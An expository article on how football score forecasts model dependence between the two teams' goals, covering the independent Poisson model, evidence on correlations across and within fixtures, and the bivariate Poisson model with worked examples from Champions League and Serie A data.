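# Modelling the dependence between the two teams' goals in football score forecasts

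## Score forecasts and the probabilities behind them

A score forecast for a football match gives a probability to every possible final score, such as 0-0, 1-0 or 0-1. Forecasters usually first estimate how many goals each team would score on average if the match could be replayed many times. They then turn those two averages into probabilities for the scores, which requires an assumption about how the two teams' goals are related. The simplest assumption is that they are independent. Statisticians have been amending it since at least the 1990s, but it is still widely used.

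X is the number of goals scored by the home team (or the first-named team, on neutral ground), and Y is the number scored by the away team. The score matrix is the table of all the probabilities P(X = i, Y = j), with a row for each value of X and a column for each value of Y. No rule limits the number of goals, so the full matrix is infinite and forecasters cut it off. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (Shelopugin and Sirotkin, 2026) keeps 0 to 14 goals for each team and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

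The other common forecasts are sums over cells of this table. The probability of a home win is the sum of all cells with X greater than Y, the probability of a draw is the sum of the diagonal, and the probability of an away win is the sum of the rest. The probability of "more than 2.5 goals" is the sum of the cells where X + Y is at least 3. An exact score is a single cell, so two forecasters can agree on the probability of a draw but give quite different probabilities for 0-0.

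### Joint, marginal and conditional probabilities

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a tiny matrix. Imagine a dismal league in which no team ever scores more than once, with these probabilities for one match:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| X = 1 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells give the joint distribution of X and Y. The totals at the edges give the marginal distributions, which describe each team without regard to the other. The home team scores with probability 0.60 and the away team with probability 0.50.

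A conditional distribution describes one team's goals given a stated number for the other. Dividing a row or column by its total gives this distribution. The away team scored with probability 0.34/0.60 = 0.57 if the home team scored and 0.16/0.40 = 0.40 if it did not, so here knowing X changes the forecast of Y.

X and Y are independent when knowing one does not change the probabilities for the other, or equivalently when every cell equals its row total times its column total. Independence with these totals would put 0.20 in both cells of the top row and 0.30 in both cells of the bottom row. The draw would then have probability 0.50, compared with 0.24 + 0.34 = 0.58 in the table. Each team's goals have the same distribution in both versions, so these marginal distributions alone do not determine the forecast.

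Covariance measures how the two teams' goals vary together. It is the average of XY minus the product of the two averages, here 0.34 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.04. Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it always lies between −1 and 1. A standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Here the standard deviations are 0.49 and 0.50, so the correlation is about 0.16. The variance of total goals, X + Y, is the sum of the two variances plus twice the covariance. A positive covariance therefore generally makes very low and very high totals more likely, without changing the average total.

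If the two teams' goal counts are independent, their covariance is zero. But once the score matrix has more than two rows and columns, dependent counts can also have zero covariance, because a positive link in one corner can cancel a negative one in another. This is a reason to be careful with any single measure of dependence.

### Where the two expected values come from

Real matrices need a rule for filling in many cells from a few numbers, and the usual rule starts from the Poisson distribution. If a team's expected number of goals is λ, the distribution gives it exactly i goals with probability

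P(X = i) = e^(−λ) × λ^i / i!

where i! is 1 × 2 × … × i, and 0! is 1. One way to see where this comes from is to chop a match into 90 minutes and give a team that expects 1.6 goals a chance of 1.6/90 of scoring in each, regardless of what happened before. The chance of 90 blank minutes is 0.199. Chop more finely and it settles at e^(−1.6) = 0.202, the Poisson value. The scoring rate need not be constant over the match, as Penn and Donnelly (2022), in *Analysis of a double Poisson model for predicting football results*, point out, because only the total matters. What the derivation does require is that a goal has no effect on the number of goals that follow it. They concede that football does not generally behave like this.

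Before the 1980s, several authors had rejected the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, as a model of football goals. They favoured the negative binomial, a count distribution whose variance is larger than its mean. Maher (1982), in *Modelling association football scores*, returned to the Poisson but gave each team its own attacking and defensive strength. Maher treated the two teams' goals as independent and found that the model gave "a reasonably accurate description" of real scores overall, with some small systematic differences. This model is called the independent Poisson or double Poisson model.

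Forecasters now mostly write it in log-linear form. With λ for the home team's expected goals and μ for the away team's,

log λ = c + h + (home attack) − (away defence)

log μ = c + (away attack) − (home defence)

where c sets the general level of scoring and h is home advantage. The details vary. *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* (2025) has the opponent's defence with a plus sign, so that a high value there means a leaky one. In the version that Ley, Van de Wiele and Van Eetvelde (2017), in *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength*, attribute to Maher, home advantage also lowers the away team's mean.

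Team strengths are added on the log scale, so they multiply expected goals. For two average teams, all four attack and defence strengths are zero. If the general level is 1.2 goals and home advantage multiplies scoring by 4/3, the home team's expected goals are λ = 1.6 and the visitors' are μ = 1.2. If the visitors are instead 0.2 stronger in both attack and defence, the home team's expected goals fall to 1.6 × e^(−0.2) = 1.31 and the visitors' rise to 1.2 × e^(0.2) = 1.47.

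Forecasters usually estimate the strengths by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the past results most probable. For a multiplicative model without home advantage, Penn and Donnelly show that each team's expected goals, summed over its matches, must then equal the goals it scored, and likewise for goals conceded. They left out home advantage because the pandemic had weakened it. Their forecasts with this simple model won the Royal Statistical Society's prediction competition for Euro 2020. However, with San Marino in the data, the fitted model gave Belgium an average of 9.1 goals a game against them, compared with a real average of 6.5, and Penn and Donnelly dropped San Marino's matches.

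The expected values can also be estimated in other ways. Shelopugin and Sirotkin use gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, with 52 features of the teams and the fixture. Rezaei and Samadi (2026), in *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, use the recent history of the teams' Elo ratings (measures of team strength updated after each match), then treat the two goal counts as independent Poisson variables. *Predicting Qualification Thresholds in the UEFA Champions League and Europa League* (2025) uses the independent model as one of its two methods for forecasting European club matches. Whichever way λ and μ are estimated, the forecaster still has to choose how to turn them into a matrix of score probabilities.

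### A worked match

The match between the two average teams, with λ = 1.6 and μ = 1.2, will serve as the standard example from here on. Its 2.8 expected goals are close to the average of 2.69 that Shelopugin and Sirotkin report. The probability that the home team fails to score is e^(−1.6) = 0.2019, and for the away team it is e^(−1.2) = 0.3012. Under independence the two multiply:

P(0-0) = 0.2019 × 0.3012 = 0.061

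For one goal each, the Poisson formula gives 1.6 × 0.2019 = 0.3230 and 1.2 × 0.3012 = 0.3614, so

P(1-1) = 0.3230 × 0.3614 = 0.117

The same multiplication fills the rest of the matrix. This is the part up to four goals each; the totals also include higher scores.

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Y = 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.061 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.202 |
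| X = 1 | 0.097 | 0.117 | 0.070 | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.323 |
| X = 2 | 0.078 | 0.093 | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.258 |
| X = 3 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.138 |
| X = 4 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.055 |
| Total | 0.301 | 0.361 | 0.217 | 0.087 | 0.026 | 1.000 |

The probability of a draw is the sum of the diagonal cells, 0.0608 + 0.1168 + 0.0560 + 0.0120 + 0.0014 + 0.0001 = 0.247, where the last term is for 5-5. The cells below the diagonal give a home win probability of 0.467, and those above it give an away win probability of 0.286. The probability of three or more goals in total is 0.531.

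The most likely score is 1-1, yet the draw is the least likely of the three results. Publishing only the most likely score would therefore give a rather misleading picture of this match. *From Score Matrices to Football-Aware Match-State Simulation* (2026) makes the general point that one exact score hides the uncertainty.

The draw probability also depends on how many goals the teams are expected to score. Shelopugin and Sirotkin calculate that two equal teams whose goals are independent draw with probability 29.1% if each is expected to score 1.1 goals, and 23.4% if each is expected to score 1.6. If a forecast gives too few draws, the only problem may therefore be that its expected goals are too high.

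### Scoring the forecast

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Higher is better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. If the worked match ends 1-1, the exact-score forecast scores log 0.117 = −2.15 (natural logarithm). Scored only on the result, a draw, it gets log 0.247 = −1.40. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the rule back at least to 1952 and list it as strictly proper, which means that a forecaster maximises her expected score only by stating the probabilities she believes.

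The ranked probability score (RPS) treats home win, draw and away win as an ordered scale. It compares cumulative probabilities with what happened:

RPS = ½ × [(p_H − o_H)² + (p_H + p_D − o_H − o_D)²]

where p_H and p_D are the forecast probabilities of a home win and a draw, and each o is 1 if that result occurred and 0 if not. Lower is better. For the same 1-1 draw, the first bracket is 0.467 − 0 and the second is 0.714 − 1, so the RPS is ½ × (0.218 + 0.082) = 0.150. A home win would have given 0.183 and an away win 0.364. For a sense of scale, Ley and colleagues' best model averaged 0.195 over 3,300 Premier League matches, while a forecast of one third for everything gets 0.278 on a win for either side and 0.111 on a draw.

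The log score and the RPS can rank forecasts differently. *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, by Constantinou and Fenton, compares two forecasts of a match that the home team wins. Both gave the home win 0.6, but one gave the draw 0.3 and the away win 0.1, and the other reversed those two probabilities. The log score is the same for both. The RPS, where lower is better, is 0.085 for the first and 0.125 for the second. Constantinou and Fenton think the first should score better, since a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, disputes this. One result cannot show which of two forecasts was better without the true probabilities behind it, and in Wheatcroft's simulations the log score identified the perfect forecasts faster than the RPS did.

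Moving some probability from 1-1 to 0-0 leaves the RPS unchanged, because the total probability of a draw is the same. A log score on the exact scoreline reflects the shift, so it seems better for studying dependence, though scorelines are noisy and it takes many matches to detect small differences.

### Independent, but still linked

"Independent" in the model's name means that X and Y are independent once λ and μ are fixed, that is, within one match between two known teams. Across many different matches, they can still be strongly related because, as Ley and colleagues note, each team's strength affects both means.

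Suppose half the fixtures in a competition have λ = 2.4 and μ = 0.6, and the other half have λ = 0.8 and μ = 1.8. The averages are again 1.6 and 1.2. Within each match the goals are independent, so the average of XY is 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44 in the first group and 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 in the second. Over the whole competition the covariance is 1.44 − 1.6 × 1.2 = −0.48, and the correlation is −0.26. This correlation comes entirely from mixing strong and weak opponents. The mixing also raises the variance of the home goals from 1.6 to 2.24, which may partly explain why the negative binomial looked better before Maher gave the teams separate strengths.

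A correlation measured over a season therefore does not refute the independent model, and a forecast that includes the team strengths already includes this link. The narrower question that remains is whether, given the two expected values, knowing one team's goals should change the forecast of the other's. The independent model leaves that forecast unchanged. If someone learns only that the home team scored twice in the worked match, dividing the X = 2 row of the matrix by its total gives the away team no goals with probability 0.301, one with 0.361 and two with 0.217, the same as before.

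## Are the two teams' goals dependent? Evidence across matches and within one fixture

Statisticians disagree about whether home and away goals are positively or negatively correlated. According to *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction*, it is "widely recognised" that the two scores are positively correlated, but *On the dependency of soccer scores* (2018) reports that several studies found a moderate negative correlation. They disagree partly because they are discussing two different quantities: the correlation across matches and the correlation within one fixture.

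The across-match correlation is calculated over many matches between different teams. It is far easier to measure than within-fixture dependence, which is any link that remains between X and Y once λ and μ are known.

### The law of total covariance

Pick a match at random from a season. In that fixture, by the definition of covariance, the average of XY is λμ plus the covariance of X and Y within the fixture. Averaging this over all the fixtures and subtracting the product of the overall averages of X and Y gives the law of total covariance:

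Cov(X, Y) = average within-fixture covariance + Cov(λ, μ)

Cov(λ, μ) is the covariance of the two teams' expected goals across fixtures. It is negative if the away team tends to have low expected goals when the home team has high ones.

Suppose the two teams' goals are independent in every match, with means λ = 2.2 and μ = 0.8 in half of a league's matches and λ = 1.0 and μ = 1.9 in the other half. The overall averages are 1.6 and 1.35. In the first half of the matches, λ is 0.6 above its average and μ is 0.55 below; in the other half, λ is 0.6 below and μ is 0.55 above. The product of the deviations is always −0.33, so Cov(λ, μ) = −0.33. Because the goals have zero covariance within each match, their covariance across the league is also −0.33.

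The differences between fixtures also add to the Poisson variances, giving 1.6 + 0.6² = 1.96 for home goals and 1.35 + 0.55² = 1.65 for away goals. The correlation is therefore −0.33/√(1.96 × 1.65) = −0.18.

In this league, the home team's goals have no effect on the away team's goals; they only indicate which kind of fixture it was. But the visitors average 1.65 goals when the home team fails to score and 1.06 when it scores three, so someone who saw only the scores could easily conclude that home goals suppress away goals.

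By the same arithmetic, an overall correlation of zero does not prove that the two teams' goals are independent within a fixture. If this league's overall correlation were zero, the average within-fixture covariance would have to be +0.33 to cancel the effect of mixing different fixtures.

In *A Bayesian bivariate conditional Poisson regression for goal dependence*, Nolan, Barreto-Souza and colleagues (2026) studied 1,140 Premier League matches with a model in which the away team's expected goals depend on how many the home team scored. They estimate that each extra home goal cuts the away team's expected goals by about 10%, and suggest that teams protecting a lead may be one reason. But their model accounts for attendance and fouls but not for team strength, a limitation they acknowledge. In the invented league above, the away average falls by about 14% per home goal even though no team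 is protecting a lead. Some of the 10% may well be a real reaction to the score, but this model cannot separate that from the effect of mixing strong and weak teams.

### Correlations over whole leagues

Petretta, Schiavon and Diquigiovanni (2022), in *On the dependence in football match outcomes*, distinguish the correlation between the two teams' goals across matches from the correlation within a given fixture. Across matches, one would expect a negative correlation, because a team that scores a lot has probably outclassed its opponent and so should concede little. Within a given fixture, the correlation could be different, for example if a strong team eases off against a weak one to save energy. They measure the across-match correlation as a rough guide because they consider the within-fixture correlation practically impossible to observe.

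Their data are 9,130 matches from the top leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, from 2014–15 to 2018–19. The correlation between home and away goals is −0.085. They tested it with a bootstrap, generating artificial results with home and away goals drawn independently to see how large a correlation chance alone produces. The p-value was below 0.001. The evidence was similarly strong in each league except Italy, where the p-value was 0.026.

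They also tested whether the dependence is confined to scores in which neither team gets more than one goal, as the Dixon–Coles adjustment assumes. When they treated zero goals and one goal as the same event, the correlation was still negative (p < 0.001).

The correlation is real but small. A straight-line prediction of away goals from home goals would account for less than 1% of the variance in away goals.

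The individual scores are more informative. Petretta and colleagues divided the frequency of each score by the product of its two marginal frequencies. In their table, rounded here, a value of 100 means independence.

| Home goals | Away 0 | Away 1 | Away 2 | Away 3 | Away 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 93 | 101 | 115 | 140 |
| 1 | 94 | 102 | 103 | 103 | 108 |
| 2 | 99 | 103 | 103 | 89 | 84 |
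| 3 | 108 | 101 | 91 | 99 | 59 |
| 4 | 121 | 99 | 89 | 68 | 53 |

Heavy defeats such as 4-0 and 0-4 were clearly more common than expected if the two teams' goals were independent. A 4-4 draw was only about half as common as expected, though it is so rare that the standard error is 15 percentage points. The 1-0 and 0-1 scores were 6% and 7% less common than expected, with standard errors of about 2 percentage points. Goalless draws occurred at 99% of the expected rate.

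It looks less ordinary beside what a mix of fixtures would produce by itself. Take another invented league, with means of 1.96 and 0.84 in half the matches and 1.24 and 1.56 in the other half. If the goals in each match are independent, the across-match correlation is −0.085, the same as in the real data. The ratios for some of the scores are:

| Score | Petretta and colleagues' data | Invented league |
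|---|---|---|
| 0-0 | 99 | 88 |
| 1-0 | 94 | 96 |
| 0-1 | 93 | 98 |
| 1-1 | 102 | 99 |
| 4-0 | 121 | 117 |
| 0-4 | 140 | 124 |
| 4-4 | 53 | 64 |

The mix alone gets fairly close to the lopsided scores and to 4-4. But it predicts that 0-0 should be 12% rarer than the product of the marginals, and in the data it is not. Two kinds of fixture are a crude stand-in for five leagues, but a more realistic spread with the same covariance should give a similar answer, because the ratio for 0-0 is roughly 1 + Cov(λ, μ), here 1 − 0.13, as long as the means do not vary too widely. The observed 99 is therefore a hint that goalless draws are more common within fixtures than the independent model allows.

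### Why the published correlations differ

Other measurements are mostly closer to zero. In *Football fever* (2008), Bittner, Nußbaumer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.031 in about 12,800 German Bundesliga matches between 1963 and 2005. In about 7,700 matches in East Germany's Oberliga, they found −0.015, which is not much more than one standard error from zero. Petretta and colleagues report that Karlis and Ntzoufras (2000) found a small positive correlation in combined data from 24 European championships. The slides *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Analysis of Soccer Data* (2003) describe the correlation as usually below 0.05 and not significant, but able to affect a model's results.

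Lazarou (2025), in *Dixon and Coles Negative Binomial Model for Football*, studied more recent seasons, from 2021–22 to 2023–24, in the English, Spanish, German and Dutch top divisions. The correlation between the two teams' goals was negative in ten of the twelve league seasons and slightly positive in the other two, both Spanish. The ratio for goalless draws also varied by league. On the same scale as above, it was 79 in England and 103 in Spain, with standard errors of 7 or 8.

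Some of this scatter is chance. When the true correlation is near zero, an estimate from n matches has a standard error of about 1/√n. That is 0.05 for a season of 380 matches, so a league's estimate could easily be −0.07 one year and +0.03 the next with no change in how its teams play. For 9,130 matches the standard error is 0.01, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between −0.085 and the −0.031 of the older Bundesliga data.

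The formulas for log λ and log μ suggest where real differences could come from. If opponents are paired at random and home advantage is the same for everyone, then

Cov(log λ, log μ) = Var(c) − 2 Cov(attack, defence)

where c is the general level of scoring, which can differ between the seasons or leagues in the data, and a high defence value means a good defence. If the teams with the best attacks also have the best defences, the covariance of attack and defence is positive, which pushes the correlation of the goals down. Groll, Kneib and colleagues (2016), in *Who’s the Favourite?*, describe this happening in an earlier fit to World Cup matches, where the estimated strengths alone made the two teams' predicted scores negatively correlated. In a league of evenly matched teams there is little of this effect. If some teams were simply more open than others, scoring and conceding more, the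 sign would even reverse.

Pooling seasons or leagues with different scoring levels increases the covariance between the two teams' goals through Var(c), though perhaps not by much. In Nolan and colleagues' three seasons, home teams averaged 1.57, 1.35 and 1.80 goals, and away teams 1.25, 1.34 and 1.48. These differences between seasons add only about 0.01 to the covariance.

International football has the widest gaps between opponents. Bittner and colleagues note that any country may enter World Cup qualifying, and attribute the unusually frequent high scores there to differences in skill. McHale and Scarf (2011), in *Modelling the dependence of goals scored by opposing teams*, found a negative dependence between the goals of national teams, which is consistent with these wide gaps.

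McHale and Scarf had found slight positive correlation or none between the two teams' goals in Premier League matches from August 2003 to March 2006. But in their 2007 paper, *Modelling soccer matches using bivariate discrete distributions with general dependence structure*, the two teams' shots were negatively dependent. The contrast is not very surprising, because goals are so few that chance obscures much of the difference between teams. Suppose that in the first invented league, where the correlation was −0.18, each goal takes ten shots on average and the two teams' shot counts are independent Poisson variables within each match. The mean shot counts are then ten times the mean goal counts, and the correlation of shots across matches is −0.69, even though the imbalance between the teams is the same.

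### Measuring dependence within a fixture

Ideally, one would replay a single fixture many times with both teams unchanged. A correlation of 0.05 between their goals would need about 1,600 replays to be two standard errors from zero. In a league, each pair of teams meets only twice a season, once at each ground. Petretta and colleagues doubt that combining seasons solves the problem, because new players and managers can change a team's strength a lot from one year to the next.

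Statisticians therefore pool different fixtures after adjusting for team strengths. They estimate the two teams' expected goals, λ and μ, for every match and subtract them from the actual goals, X and Y, to get the residuals X − λ and Y − μ. With perfect estimates, the average product of the two residuals would equal the average within-fixture covariance, up to chance. Alternatively, they add up the predicted probabilities of each score over all the matches and compare the total with the number of times the score occurred. This can reveal a surplus of one score even when the covariance is close to zero.

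Heuer, Müller and Rubner (2010), in *Soccer*, compared predicted and actual scores in this way for twenty Bundesliga seasons between 1987 and 2008. They estimated each team's strength from its other 33 matches of the season, so that a match's result could not influence its own prediction. Because part of any record is luck, they pulled the estimates towards the league average, keeping 71% of a team's average goal difference and 28% of its deviation from the average in total goals. They then assumed that the two teams' goals followed independent Poisson distributions.

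The predicted goal differences agreed very well with the real ones except near zero, where there were more draws and fewer one-goal wins than predicted. The main discrepancy was at 0-0, which occurred over 20% more often than predicted. Draws of 3-3 or higher were about as common as they would be if the two teams scored independently. As a possible cause of the extra draws, *How does the past of a soccer match influence its future?* (2012) mentions that teams who are level late in the match may both stop trying so hard to score.

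Bittner and colleagues had earlier found more high scores than a Poisson distribution predicts, and proposed that each goal makes a team more likely to score again. Heuer and colleagues reproduced the distribution of a team's goals almost perfectly, up to eight in a match, without this effect, using only the differences in strength between teams. As with the correlation between the two teams' goals, mixing unlike fixtures can make it look as if goals influence other goals. Bittner and colleagues admit in a note that they cannot exclude this explanation with their data.

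A team's form on the day could also link the two scores, since a team playing unusually well should both score more and concede less. If this effect were large, a team that beat expectations in the first half would tend to do so again in the second. Heuer and colleagues found no sign of this pattern. They estimated the variance due to form on the day at −0.04 ± 0.06, compared with 0.44 for known differences in strength.

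### Limits of the residual method

Estimated strengths are never perfect, and the errors create a dependence of their own. Even with 33 matches per team, Heuer and colleagues put the variance of the error in the expected goal difference at 0.12, over a quarter of that 0.44. If a forecast overrates the home team relative to the visitors, X tends to fall below its estimate and Y to rise above it. Writing e and f for the errors in λ and μ,

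Cov(e, f) = ¼ [Var(e + f) − Var(e − f)]

so an error variance of 0.12 in the goal difference contributes −0.03 to the covariance of the residuals. As a correlation this is about −0.02, although errors in the expected total, e + f, offset some of it. A residual correlation of −0.02 could therefore come entirely from imperfect ratings. Ratings that react slowly when a team improves or declines would presumably make this worse.

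Within-fixture dependence is relative to the information a forecast uses. If the home team's best striker is injured on the morning of the match, a forecaster who knows this will have a different λ from one who does not, and may have a different amount of dependence left to model.

Groll and colleagues tested whether the two teams' scores are still dependent once a model has good information about both teams. They fitted a model with 15 candidate variables to the European Championships of 2004, 2008 and 2012. The model included an extra covariance between the two scores, which the fitting procedure could increase from a starting value near zero if that improved the fit, but it never did. For the expected goals, the procedure selected the bookmaker's odds, the market value of the squad and a measure of the strength of the country's clubs. Groll and colleagues conclude that two independent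 Poisson distributions are enough if their means already contain information about both teams. That seems too strong for the evidence. The three tournaments had only 93 matches in total, so an estimated correlation would have a standard error of about 0.10. The model could also represent only positive extra covariance, so it would have missed a negative one of any size.

Better evidence comes from the five big leagues, where Petretta and colleagues fitted team strengths and a dependence parameter together in their Mar-Co model. The 95% confidence interval for the parameter comfortably includes zero in England, Italy and Spain, and just reaches it in France. It is clearly negative only in Germany. The raw correlation was significant in all five leagues, so most of it seems to have come from the mix of strong and weak teams. The German result is hard to reconcile with Heuer and colleagues'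 finding that the two teams' goals in the same league were nearly independent, apart from the extra draws. The Bundesliga may have changed since 2008, or the ratings may have missed some of the differences between its clubs.

A single figure for a whole league could hide differences between matches. McHale and Scarf (2011) modelled each national team's expected goals from information about the match. They found little dependence between the goals of closely matched teams, and increasingly negative dependence as matches became more uneven. This could be a real feature of one-sided games, but the same pattern would appear if the match information understated the largest differences in strength.

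## A shared goal component: the bivariate Poisson model

The simplest way to make the two teams' goals in a match depend on each other is to give both scores a shared component. In the bivariate Poisson model, this component is a hidden count added to each team's goals. According to Groll and colleagues, Maher was one of the first to apply the model to football, in 1982. Later forecasters adopted the version that Karlis and Ntzoufras introduced in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Analysis of Soccer Data using Bivariate Poisson Regression Models* (2003).

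### Building the score matrix

The bivariate Poisson model uses three independent Poisson counts, Z1, Z2 and Z0, with means λ1, λ2 and λ0. The home team's goals are X = Z1 + Z0 and the away team's goals are Y = Z2 + Z0. A sum of independent Poisson counts is Poisson, so X is Poisson with mean λ = λ1 + λ0, and Y is Poisson with mean μ = λ2 + λ0. Each team's marginal distribution is the same as in the independent model with those means, but the probabilities of individual scorelines in the matrix change.

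Z1 and Z2 have no connection with each other or with Z0, so the covariance comes from the shared part alone:

Cov(X, Y) = Var(Z0) = λ0

λ0 is a variance and cannot be negative, so this model cannot represent negative dependence. If the data contain negative dependence, the best fit sets λ0 to zero, which gives the independent model. This is one reason why Nolan and colleagues preferred a conditional model, which allows both positive and negative dependence. Positive dependence is also limited in the bivariate Poisson model, because λ0 cannot exceed the smaller of λ and μ.

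Ley and colleagues suggest that Z0 might reflect the conditions of the game. It is not a count of real goals, because no goal counts for both sides.

A score of i-j can come about with no shared goals, with one, and so on up to the smaller of i and j. Adding these possibilities gives

P(X = i, Y = j) = e^(−(λ1 + λ2 + λ0)) × Σ [λ1^(i−k) / (i−k)!] × [λ2^(j−k) / (j−k)!] × [λ0^k / k!]

where k is the number of shared goals. With λ0 = 0 only the k = 0 term is left, and the formula becomes the product of two Poisson probabilities.

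In the worked match, setting λ0 to 0.1 and keeping the expected goals at 1.6 and 1.2 gives λ1 = 1.5 and λ2 = 1.1. The correlation is 0.1/√(1.6 × 1.2) = 0.07. A goalless draw occurs when all three counts are zero, so its probability is e^(−2.7) = 0.067. A 1-1 draw occurs when both separate counts are one and the shared count is zero, or when the shared count is one and both separate counts are zero, so its probability is e^(−2.7) × (1.5 × 1.1 + 0.1) = 0.118.

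| | Independent | λ0 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0-0 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| 1-0 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| 0-1 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| 1-1 | 0.117 | 0.118 |
| 2-0 | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| 0-2 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| 2-2 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| 3-0 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 3-3 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Home win | 0.467 | 0.464 |
| Draw | 0.247 | 0.258 |
| Away win | 0.286 | 0.278 |

About 60% of the increase in the probability of a draw comes from 0-0, while the probability of 1-1 hardly changes. If each team's expected goals are held fixed, the model always multiplies the probability of 0-0 by e^(λ0), which is 1.105 here.

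This pattern does not match the surplus of draws that Heuer and colleagues found in the Bundesliga, where 0-0 was over 20% more common than independence predicted. In the worked match, a λ0 of 0.18 would make 0-0 20% more likely, but it would also make 3-3 about 24% more likely and 1-0 about 6% more likely. In the Bundesliga, high-scoring draws were about as common as independence predicted, and one-goal wins were rarer than predicted.

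### The shared part and the goal difference

When one score is subtracted from the other, the shared part cancels:

X − Y = (Z1 + Z0) − (Z2 + Z0) = Z1 − Z2

The goal difference therefore has the same distribution, called the Skellam distribution, as in an independent model with means λ1 and λ2. The worked match with λ0 = 0.1 has exactly the same probabilities of a home win, draw and away win as a match between independent teams who expect 1.5 and 1.1 goals. Someone who sees only the results or winning margins cannot tell a shared component from lower scoring.

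The two models do differ in total goals. The probability of three or more is 0.524 in the shared model and 0.482 in the independent model with means of 1.5 and 1.1. It was 0.531 in the original independent model, which had means of 1.6 and 1.2.

Karlis and Ntzoufras use the draw to argue that even a small correlation matters. With expected goals of 1.1 and 1, a covariance of 0.1 raises the probability of a draw from 0.299 to 0.318. They also imagine betting against someone whose odds come from the independent model when the goals are correlated. If each team's expected goals are 1 and the covariance is 0.1, the average gain is 6.6% of the stake, before any bookmaker's margin. With a covariance of 0.05, it is 3.2%.

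These calculations assume that everyone knows the expected goals exactly. Ignoring a covariance of 0.1 has the same effect on the forecast of the result as overestimating each team's expected goals by 0.1, and few forecasters can be sure of avoiding that error.

### One team's goals given the other's

The model also factorises. Suppose the home team scored i goals. Each of them was a shared goal with probability λ0/λ, independently of the others, so the number of shared goals follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in i tosses of a biased coin. The away team's goals are this number plus the separate Poisson count Z2. Their mean is

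E(Y | X = i) = λ2 + i × λ0/λ

In the worked match, the away team's expected goals are 1.1 + 0.0625i when the home team scores i goals. This gives 1.10 if the home team scores none, 1.225 if it scores two and 1.35 if it scores four. The probability that the away team fails to score is 0.333 when the home team scores none and 0.293 when it scores two, compared with 0.301 in both cases under independence. In this model, the relationship between home goals and expected away goals is always linear, and its slope is never negative.

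Starting from the away goals gives a home mean of 1.5 + 0.083j and the same score matrix. The order matters in some of the conditional models that follow.

AlMuhayfith, Alzaid and Omair (2016), in *On bivariate Poisson regression models*, used the factorisation to speed up fitting. Their conditional method fits an ordinary Poisson regression to one count, then a binomial-plus-Poisson regression to the other count given the first. Each fit is a smaller problem than the joint method, which estimates λ1, λ2 and λ0 together from the full formula.

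They tested it on health data, not football. The first data set covered 5,190 single-person households from an Australian survey, and the two counts were doctor's consultations and prescribed medicines. In R, a statistical programming language, one version of the model took 19.7 seconds with the joint method and 7.4 with the conditional one. For 5,000 patients of a hospital in Riyadh, a model with 45 parameters took 51 seconds with the joint method and 6 with the conditional one.

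They compared the fits with the AIC, which penalises the log-likelihood for each extra parameter; lower is better. For the hospital model the values were 64,189 and 64,191, so the fit was practically the same. The two methods cannot be exactly equivalent when the means depend on explanatory variables, although they argue otherwise. The joint method uses separate exponential formulas for λ1 and λ0, whereas the conditional method uses a single one for their sum, and a sum of two exponentials is not generally an exponential. The AIC gap was not trivial in the version of the Australian model timed above, where the joint method gave 19,913 and the conditional method 19,864.

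For football, the time saved matters mainly to someone who refits the model after every round of matches. A more useful advantage of the conditional method may be that team strengths multiply the first team's total expected goals, as they do in the independent model.

### Fitting with the EM algorithm

Z0 is not observed. If it were, the joint method would need only three ordinary Poisson regressions, for X − Z0, Y − Z0 and Z0. Earlier methods of maximising the likelihood sometimes failed to converge, so in *Bivariate Poisson and Diagonal Inflated Bivariate Poisson Regression Models in R* (2005), Karlis and Ntzoufras published software that uses the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm.

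The algorithm starts from a guess at the parameters and computes, for each match, the expected number of shared goals given the score:

s = λ0 × P(i−1, j−1) / P(i, j)

If either team failed to score, s is zero. With the parameters of the worked match, s is 0.06 after a 1-1 draw, 0.21 after 2-2 and 0.42 after 3-3. The algorithm then treats these values as observed data, fits the three regressions and uses the new parameters to recompute s. It repeats these two steps until the likelihood stops improving. This can take many rounds, and a demonstration with 100 artificial observations and only three parameters needed 164.

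### Results in the Champions League and Serie A

Karlis and Ntzoufras fitted the model to 157 Champions League matches from 2000–01. Adding a constant λ0 to the independent model raised the log-likelihood from −432.65 to −430.59, with a p-value of 0.042. The AIC improved slightly, while the BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, got slightly worse. Letting λ0 vary with the home team, the away team or both required up to 62 more parameters and did not significantly improve the fit. Their fitted scores included 17.3 goalless draws, compared with 10 in the actual matches.

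The evidence was much stronger in Italy's Serie A in 1991–92, a season of 306 matches. The log-likelihood rose from −771.5 to −765.0, and the estimate of λ0 was 0.26. For two average teams the fitted means were about 1.16 and 0.82 goals, so the correlation within a fixture was about 0.27. The drawn matches explain this correlation, which is far higher than most of the evidence on within-fixture dependence suggests.

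| Number of draws | 0-0 | 1-1 | 2-2 | 3-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 38 | 58 | 10 | 4 |
| Independent model | 38 | 33 | 9 | 1 |
| Bivariate Poisson | 49 | 35 | 11 | 2 |
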